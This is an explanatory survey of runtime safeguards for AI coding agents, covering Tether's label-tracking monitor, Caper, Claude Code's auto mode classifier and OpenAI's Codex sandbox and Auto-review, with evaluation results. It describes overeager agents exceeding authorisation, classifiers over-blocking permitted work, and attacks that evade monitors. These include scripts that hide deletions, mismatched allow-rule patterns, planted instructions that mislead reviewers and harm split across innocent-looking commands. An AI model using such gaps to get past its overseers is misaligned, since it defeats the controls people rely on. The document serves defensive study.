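*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 190 short coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. Three kinds of tool-call check detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, and they missed almost all of those where a harmless-looking command hid the forbidden action inside another program. The ActPlane system, which monitors the operating system instead, detected 77% of the violations.

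Tether has to observe a command's effects without letting them reach anything that matters. Running the command would show what it does, but by then it may have deleted files or sent data.

### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In the example that Sistla and colleagues use, `data/servers.csv` holds a company's inventory and is sensitive, while `scratch/report.txt` is a harmless status report. The agent may use the inventory locally and may upload reports to GitHub, but it must never send the inventory there. It proposes three commands:

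| Step | Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, character for character. Tether can tell them apart because it keeps a label for every file and updates the label when data moves. In simplified form, the rule is:

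```
on uploadNet(src, dest)
if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
then allow else deny
```

Here σ[src, content] is the label on the contents of the file being uploaded, and ⊑ means "is no more restricted than".

The rule still works if the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, because each copy passes the label on. Tether allows the agent to copy a public template to a new file and upload that file. Schneider's two-state monitor would also stop the inventory upload, but it would stop every harmless upload after the agent had read a file, too.

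A log of past actions is a weaker substitute for labels. Amazon's policy language Dogwood can refuse to upload a file if the log shows that somebody copied the inventory to it within a set period, 24 hours by default. Each additional copy in between requires another rule. To cover chains of up to k copies with m kinds of copying action, the policy writer needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three kinds and up to four copies require 120 patterns, none of which would match a chain of five copies. The policy writer could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but this would also block the harmless template.

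### Running the command on a disposable copy

A component called Isolate runs the command and works out its effects. A separate monitor then applies the policy. For each command, Tether goes through these steps:

1. Isolate lays an empty, writable layer over the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes and deletions go into the layer.
2. Isolate runs the command and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read it, contact a server and so on. It uses `strace`, a standard Linux tool.
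3. All network traffic goes through a local proxy, a program that holds each outgoing request until the monitor has checked everything the command has done so far. The proxy then forwards the request or drops it.
4. Isolate translates the system calls and the proxy's records into a short list of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, write, copy, delete, upload and gaining administrator rights.
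5. The monitor checks the actions against the policy. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes in the layer to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

A rule about deletion therefore applies to the delete action, however the agent writes the command. It covers deletions that the `rm -rf` hook from Anthropic's reference misses because they are written differently.

After approval, Tether keeps the result of the run it has already checked. The agent doesn't run the command again, so a program can't pass the check and then break a rule on a second run. But if a command sends a permitted network request and then breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall the request.

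The layer comes from `try`, a tool that lets people inspect a command's changes before accepting them. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe it in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*. They designed it for mistakes and accidents, and programs that deliberately try to get around it are outside its stated scope. Tether uses the same approach against attackers, so it relies on the layer for protection that Lamprou and colleagues did not promise.

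The translation in step 4 involves some guesswork. System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the written data came from the first file. Isolate assumes that it did. If the program read one file before writing, Isolate records the new file as a copy of it, and if the program read several, Isolate records a combination of them all. If the program printed anything to the terminal, Isolate records that the agent read every file the program had read. These assumptions help Tether avoid missing a leak, but they also make it wrongly block some commands.

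### How the labels change

Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning the text that the model has seen so far. Call this label T, and write σ(f) for the label on the contents of file f. The sign ⊔ means the more restrictive of two labels. The three most important update rules are:

- Read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- Write to f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T.
- Copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ loc(g), where loc(g) is the label on the folder that contains g.

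The policy's confidentiality levels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. A second scale marks data as Trusted or Untrusted, and Tether updates both scales in the same way.

The rule for writing covers a leak that doesn't appear in system calls. Suppose the agent prints the inventory and then types three of its lines into a command that creates `scratch/notes.txt`. That command reads no file, so the trace contains no link to the inventory. But printing the inventory made T Sensitive, so the notes become Sensitive too.

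Copying doesn't change T, because the data goes from file to file without passing through the model. It also replaces the destination's label along with its contents. If the agent copied a public template over the report after step 3, the report would be Public again and the agent could upload it, provided the folder's own label was Public.

No update rule lowers T. The fuller version of the upload rule requires both T and the file to be Public, unless the destination is on an approved list. So once the agent has printed the inventory, it cannot upload even a harmless report to GitHub, although the user wanted to allow both actions. The fuller rule is justified because the model could put what it has read into the upload command itself, but it makes permission to upload depend on what the agent has already done. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add an action that removes a label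 after review, but their test policy did not need one.

### What the Lean proofs guarantee

Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor in Lean, the proof language that LEANGUARD also uses. Tether runs the same definitions that the proofs cover, so nobody has to translate a proved design into a separate program.

Some of the proofs hold for any policy. Adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal. If one policy requires a second one, nothing in the first can override a refusal by the second. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves all labels unchanged.

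Others concern the 24-rule policy from the tests. Whatever sequence of allowed actions the agent takes, and however long it is:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided none was there at the start.
- Secret data stays on local machines, and Sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services.
- No data goes to a blocked host. If there is an allow list, the agent contacts nothing outside it except local machines and the application's services.
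- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent can't gain administrator rights or edit protected files other than caches.

The first guarantee shows how such a proof works. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise T, and the policy blocks both if the data is Secret. So if T is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards. By induction, the same holds after any number of actions. Copying a Secret file does not help the agent, because the copy is also Secret and the policy blocks the agent from reading it.

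A language model drafts these proofs, and Lean checks them. The model's mistakes can waste time, but Lean won't accept a faulty proof. If the policy has a flaw, the model can instead look for a sequence of actions that exposes it.

The guarantees are about abstract actions, so they hold for real commands only if Isolate translates those commands correctly. To test this, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations, carried out each chain with randomly chosen Linux mechanisms, and compared Isolate's translation with the known answer. The tests found bugs, which they fixed, but testing can't prove that none remain. Tether also relies on the Linux kernel, the tracing tool, the layer and the proxy. By Anderson's standard, all of these belong to the security mechanism, and together they are far too large to verify completely.

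The labels also have to be right. In the test policy, a file that matches no labelling rule counts as Public and Trusted. If nobody has marked the inventory as sensitive, Tether will let the agent upload it without invalidating any of the proofs.

### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying two collections of recorded agent runs through it, command by command. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in realistic production environments. The agent did only its main task in some runs and also pursued a harmful side task, such as leaking data, in others.

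Using Claude Sonnet 5, they compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, a model-based check that the next section describes. They ran auto mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Runs | Check | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
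| | Auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode | 91.6% | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
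| | Auto mode with policy | 89.2% | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and wrongly blocked about a third as many runs as Tether did.

Auto mode often refused file edits that the task explicitly allowed. It refused fewer of them when given the policy, but the model applied the policy inconsistently and let through some requests to hosts that were not on the allowlist. It also missed attacks inside scripts when the command line did not show what the script would do, and it could reach different verdicts on the same run.

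The comparison favours Tether in two ways. The researchers included only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, whereas auto mode can also judge other runs. They also refined the shared rules by repeatedly testing drafts on benchmark runs, until the policy passed its proofs and no longer blocked too many harmless runs. The result therefore shows that one set of rules can separate these attacks from this ordinary work, but a new policy might do worse at first. Even without the tuning, zero misses in 344 attacks would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 1%.

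Someone must also specify the sensitive files, permitted folders and allowed hosts for each task. The researchers chose these settings from the description of the main task, without looking at the side task. A company would have to do something similar or accept a coarser policy.

A replay can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. In a separate test, a live model tried to get past Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system, as the researchers fixed the gaps the tests exposed. That test also covered only actions within Tether's scope.

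### Why searching many files causes false blocks

Of the 74 false blocks, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, often because installing a package changes a system file. Another seven involved hosts not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to stop both kinds of command and suggest that it could ask the user instead of blocking them. That seems reasonable for an unknown host, but a developer who only wanted to install a package would probably consider the block false.

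The other 17 involved reading sensitive or secret files, typically through a broad search. If the agent searches the whole disk for a word with `grep -r`, `grep` reads every file it can, including password files. It may print only one line from a harmless file, but the system calls show that the same program read a password file and then printed something, so Isolate must treat the output as possibly containing a password. Tether then blocks the agent's further actions.

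Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of monitoring through system calls. FORGE is similarly overcautious about the model's replies. A developer can reduce the false blocks by having the agent search only the project's folder or by keeping secrets off the machine.

Even a low rate of false blocks matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether performed as it did in the tests, it would wrongly block about 46 harmless runs for each attack it stopped. A person reviewing those blocks would soon expect each one to be a mistake.

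### What "in scope" leaves out

The 344 attacks come from runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Tether could capture and interpret it. That excludes several kinds of run:

- Background processes. Tracing stops when the main command ends, so Tether can't follow a process that continues afterwards.
- Databases. Tether tracks files, and it has no model of how data moves between tables.
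- Runs that the researchers could not reproduce, for example because they could not imitate an outside service.
- Attacks that depend on content. If the agent may edit the login code and weakens the password check, the file operations look the same as in an honest repair.

The last kind requires a person or a language model to judge what the agent wrote. Sistla and colleagues report that this kind makes up 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. They don't make clear whether these are shares of all runs or only of those outside the main test. Either way, no set of rules about files and hosts would catch these attacks without also stopping useful work.

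Tether can also bar the agent from using background processes and databases altogether. This policy could intercept a further 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. Intercepting a run means stopping it or referring it to a person, and many of these runs may be harmless. An agent whose job is to maintain a database could do little under this policy.

### Running time

Sistla and colleagues say that `strace` slowed their experiments and that faster tools could replace it, but they give no figure for how much Tether slows an agent down.

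Measurements of similar systems suggest roughly how much Tether slows commands. Lamprou and colleagues found that five scripts written by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under `try` without tracing. With tracing, short standard commands took 1.7 to 8.3 times as long. Much of the added time goes to setting up the layer, which takes a fraction of a second however long the command runs, so it matters less for a long build. Tether may well be slower than `try`, which saves time by tracing when a program opens a file, but not each later read or write.

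A tracer inside the operating system's kernel would add much less delay. ActPlane works this way, and with 32 rules it added 1.9% to the time of a replayed agent session. In the heaviest test, which compiled the Linux kernel, it added up to 8.4%. However, ActPlane makes no disposable copy. It stops a forbidden operation as it happens or just afterwards, so any changes the command has already made remain.

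### Letting a model judge the effects

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in a disposable container with no network access. It then gives a language model the user's task and a short report of what the command changed, read or tried to send. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Tether's evaluation uses 102 tasks built to test whether the report helps. In each, an ordinary request makes the agent run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

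| What the judging model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A suspicious model could prevent most of this harm from the text alone, but only by also blocking most of the safe twins. Predicting the effects reduced harm but not false blocks. Observing the effects nearly eliminated false blocks, because the results showed that the tool had done no damage.

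Wu and colleagues also ran Caper as a hook in Claude Code, in place of auto mode, with the same agent and judging model. Harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 62.7% with auto mode to 6.9% with Caper. On 682 more varied tasks from a benchmark called SABER, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The first drop is partly due to the design of the dangerous tasks, which the researchers built around harm that the command's text does not show.

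The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. Most of the total delay came from the judging model, and a typical decision took 3.2 seconds.

Caper's judge can consider whether the user asked for a deletion, which Tether's rules can't do unless someone has written the answer into the policy. But Caper offers no proof, and text in the report could mislead the model. Caper also leaves file edits made through other tools to the harness. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the system, for instance by splitting a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Tether can catch such a sequence when it leaks labelled data, because its labels carry over from one command to the next.

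## How Claude Code's auto mode uses a model as the check

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code that replaces most permission prompts with a second language model, which approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic described the design on March 25, 2026. On August 14, auto mode became the default for individual and team plans, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan. In Anthropic's first evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions.

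### Approval fatigue

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to figures from March 2026, and 97% according to figures from August. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands were probably safe, but suspects that many people approve by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

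Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

Other researchers have found similar habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide, because it showed a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

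Some companies had already tried using a model to decide whether an action should run. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built a prototype hook that sent each pending action to a small model. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the hook approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

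### The order of checks

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out a fixed order for each action:

1. Permission rules. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules in the settings, except for allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. Routine actions. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without further review. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can inspect those edits later through version control.
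3. The classifier. This is Anthropic's name for the checking model. It reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

A narrow allow rule can still let a harmful command skip the classifier, for instance if the start of the command matches the rule but the end adds a dangerous option. A developer can prevent this with the `classifyAllShell` setting, which sends almost every shell command to the classifier. Commands that would have run immediately then have to wait for the classifier's decision.

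The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage gives the model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action. Auto mode therefore fails closed, unlike most of Claude Code's hooks in their default settings.

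In March, repeated refusals ended an unattended run. Under the current documentation, a refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, which gives it more chances to find an action that the classifier wrongly allows.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

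Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, for example with a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. Ray's experiments support this concern, since a short claim that an administrator had given approval made most of the judges miss more violations.

Planted instructions usually reach the agent through tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it receives the attempted upload and can block it because the user didn't ask for it.

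Because the classifier doesn't see the results, it can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel job abc123 found that name in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic tested adding the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier some facts that don't depend on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any unsaved work exists and tells the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private repository. Developers can supply other facts through a post-action hook, in the `classifierContext` field. The hook should not copy raw tool output into this field, because that could let planted instructions reach the classifier.

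Two further checks cover gaps in this design. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier also reviews any task the agent hands to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work. Without this review, the main agent's instructions would look like a user's request when the classifier later judged the subagent's actions.

### The first evaluation

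Anthropic's March article reports results on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What it measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses, the same trade-off that Ray describes in theory.

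The 17% figure comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions were also all refused by an employee or flagged by somebody afterwards. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be more likely to miss those too. The false-block rate comes from Anthropic's own staff, and a company whose servers and repositories the classifier doesn't recognise may see more false blocks until it lists them in the settings.

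In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, which is another reason not to treat an earlier approval as consent to a new action.

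Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current documentation sets a strict standard for consent. For example, "you can force-push" does not authorize a force-push unless the message also names the branch, and the approval normally covers only one action. Anthropic's August results do not include a new miss rate for the 52 actions, so it is unclear how much the stricter standard helps.

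### Why most blocks are false when danger is rare

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds low, but most of the actions that auto mode blocks may still be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 10 of them are dangerous. The number 10 is an assumption for illustration. Suppose also that auto mode performs as it did in March, with 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses. Then:

- False blocks: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40
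- Misses: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- Correct blocks: 10 − 1.7 = 8.3
- Share of blocks that are false: 40 ÷ (40 + 8.3) ≈ 83%

About five out of six blocks are false because there are 999 harmless calls for every dangerous one. Even a small fraction of the harmless calls outnumbers all the dangerous ones. The share depends heavily on how common danger is:

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | False blocks | Correct blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are false |
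|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 48 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 32% |

If 10 calls were dangerous, the first stage alone would correctly block about nine of them, but it would also block about 849 safe calls. Adding the second stage lets more dangerous calls get through, but it is worthwhile mainly because few people would keep using a tool that interrupted them so often.

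Most of the 48 blocks in the example need not involve the user, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another method.

False blocks alone could explain the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic describes as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks had made sense, which is more informative, although it is one person's experience.

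### Auto mode compared with human approval

For its August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

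Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. They also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study is good evidence that people who click through many prompts miss obvious dangers. It may understate how well developers protect their own projects, because the testers weren't risking their own code. It also reports no false-block rate. Its commands were clearly dangerous, but auto mode's known weakness is deciding whether a user has agreed to something.

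Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review. In March it wrote that for someone who checks every action closely, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and in August it advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer at Gusto does this by turning auto mode off when working on live infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The users had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

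These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic also didn't assign users to a mode at random. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic evaluated its own product in all of these studies, and it has a commercial reason to want agents to run without interruption. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Outside tests are therefore valuable, though Anthropic paid for some of them.

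Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. Auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

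Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the rate on new ones may be higher. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

The rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives general lessons rather than rates. One lesson is that a check can block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early causes more false blocks, while waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm. Apollo has its own interest in the subject because it offers a competing product that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents (*Announcing Watcher Live*).

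Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off. The models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so the test showed very little about the classifier. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

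An independent study found a much higher miss rate on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so this figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it confirms that auto mode struggles when it has to work out what the user's authorisation covers.

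In the SABER test by Wu and colleagues, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without approval. The test used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, and Anthropic's classifier might have done better. The runs without approval used a different harness, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

In one of their tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, the user asked for a database migration and the agent ran `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. The classifier can assess a script that the agent has just written, because the script's text is in an earlier tool call, but it does not receive the contents of a program that was already in the project.

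### Fixed rules and model judgement

Some requests can't be checked without interpreting what the user meant. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A fixed rule could ban all such deletions, but it couldn't ban only the ones the user didn't want.

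By contrast, the rule "never send data to this host" has no exceptions that depend on the conversation, so code only has to compare the destination with the forbidden host. Using a model for that comparison would add a chance of error without any benefit.

| | Fixed rule | Model judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable example | "Never send data to this host" | "Clean up my branches" |
| What it needs | A condition that code can test | The conversation and a model that can interpret it |
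| Typical miss | A route or spelling that nobody listed | A vague request taken as consent |
| Same input twice | Same answer | The answer may differ |
| Effect of persuasive text | None | May change the decision |

Auto mode combines the two to some extent. An organisation can give the classifier its own rules in plain English, which Anthropic divides into three lists. A "soft deny" rule blocks an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for it. An "allow" rule creates such an exception. A "hard deny" rule blocks the action even if the user requests it. The built-in hard deny rule covers sending sensitive data outside the organisation. Developers can't remove an administrator's rules, but they can add an allow rule that overrides an administrator's soft deny.

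No exception can override a hard-deny rule, but the classifier may fail to recognise that an action matches it. For an absolute ban, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in the administrator's settings, which Claude Code enforces before it runs the classifier. Ordinary deny rules rely on pattern matching, so a rule that matches commands beginning with `git push` misses the same command with an option placed before "push". Anthropic therefore suggests a pre-action hook when a check must examine the whole command.

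If an administrator writes a new hard-deny list without the entry `"$defaults"`, the built-in rules no longer apply, including the one against leaking data.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed this", and the classifier blocks actions that would break them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it removes the message that contained a limit, the limit can disappear. Shortening the conversation doesn't affect deny rules.

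Companies that use auto mode often keep some fixed rules alongside it. Engineers at Nuro deny recursive deletion outright. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, the engineering platform manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents and research systems, found that a model-based reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts and that users may have little control over it. Auto mode's lists give users more control, but users have to know that the lists exist and how the rules interact.

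Google Cloud has a similar check for business agents, called semantic governance policies, which was in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, administrators write rules in plain English, and a gateway intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes. A judging model then checks the call against the rules and the user's request, and the call must pass both checks. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent that may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. A Google engineer warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period before enforcing them. The system also doesn't check responses that the model streams piece by piece. Some of Google's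 sample rules, such as a refund limit of $80, need no judgement, and a hook could enforce them exactly.

### How this differs from AI control

AI control research studies safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to subvert the people and systems that oversee it. A hook enforces its rule whatever the model's motive, but its author may not have planned for an agent that deliberately searches for gaps. Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes. Auto mode could also stop an agent with hidden aims if the harmful action matched a rule, and such an agent would find it harder to argue its way past the check because the checking model doesn't see its explanations. An agent that pursued its aims through actions that each looked harmless would be much harder to catch.

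## How OpenAI combines sandboxes, network rules and logs for its own coding agents

When OpenAI's staff use Codex, a sandbox limits which files and network addresses its commands can reach, and a second model reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a model judges most shell commands. OpenAI (2026) described its set-up on May 8, covering the sandbox, network rules, command rules and logs, but did not mention hooks, although Codex already had them.

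### Limits set by the company

OpenAI's published settings cover five things:

- Sandbox mode. Staff can let Codex only read files, or also write to certain folders. They can't select the mode that removes the sandbox.
- Writable folders. Codex can write to `~/development`, where developers keep their projects, without asking.
- Network destinations. Codex can contact OpenAI's subdomains and Microsoft's login service. It can't contact pastebin.com, a site where anyone can publish text. Unfamiliar domains need approval.
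- Commands. Codex can run some harmless commands outside the sandbox without asking, such as viewing a proposed code change on GitHub. Other rules block dangerous commands or require approval for them.
- Login. Staff must sign in through OpenAI's company workspace, so that Codex's activity is available in the company's logs.

The sandbox modes and network rules are requirements, which users cannot override. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a company can set requirements through OpenAI's cloud service or install them on each machine. If Codex can't fetch the cloud requirements and has no valid stored copy, it continues without them. OpenAI uses both methods for its own staff, and any rule also installed on the machine would still apply in that case.

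Administrators can put managed hooks in the same requirements. They can also turn off `unified_exec`, which Codex hooks do not fully cover.

Another requirement forbids Codex to read certain files, such as every `.env` file. It covers both Codex's file tools and the commands Codex runs, except on native Windows, where it covers only the file tools. The serpro69 project's hooks did not cover every tool, so for the rest it could only instruct the model not to open such files.

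The sandbox also helps meet Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the `.codex` folder, which holds Codex's settings, stays read-only even inside a writable project. So a command in the sandbox can't change those settings, though it could still edit a hook script stored elsewhere in the project.

### A request to an unfamiliar domain

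Suppose an employee asks Codex to update a project's test data. Codex proposes to run a script that downloads the data from a site on neither of OpenAI's lists. The request then goes through these steps:

1. Before the command starts, Codex compares it with the command rules. If the company had a pre-action hook for shell commands, it would run at this stage too. Both checks receive only the command, such as `python update_data.py`, which does not name the site.
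2. Codex runs the script in the sandbox. The script can write only to permitted folders, and its network traffic goes through a proxy.
3. The proxy looks for the domain on the two lists. If a domain were on both, the proxy would block it. This one is on neither, so the proxy blocks the connection and Codex asks for approval.
4. The request goes to Auto-review, a second Codex agent that takes the place of the person who would otherwise approve it. Auto-review receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. It would probably approve a download that the employee had asked for, but should refuse an upload of private code.
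5. If Auto-review approves, the connection goes ahead. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method or ask the user. If the review crashes or times out, the connection stays blocked.
6. The log records the employee's prompt, the approval decision, the proxy's decision and the result of the command.

Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

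Domain patterns need to be written as carefully as hook matchers. The entry `*.openai.com` covers `api.openai.com` but not `openai.com` itself, so Codex would treat OpenAI's main site as unfamiliar and send requests to it for unnecessary review.

Few actions get as far as a review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI:

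| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer method | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. These figures depend on how a company sets up its sandbox, and they do not measure how many of the 713 approvals were correct. In a separate test, Auto-review missed about 10% of synthetic overeager actions.

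Auto-review also receives the results of tool calls, which Anthropic withholds from its auto mode classifier. These results give auto-review more context, but they can also contain planted instructions. During testing, OpenAI found that attackers could mislead auto-review into approving some commands.

Auto-review never assesses the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there without requesting approval. An agent can also do harm there by mistake, for example by deleting the only copy of some data in a writable folder. The choice of writable folders and allowed network addresses therefore matters at least as much as the reviewer's accuracy.

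### How a sandbox differs from a hook

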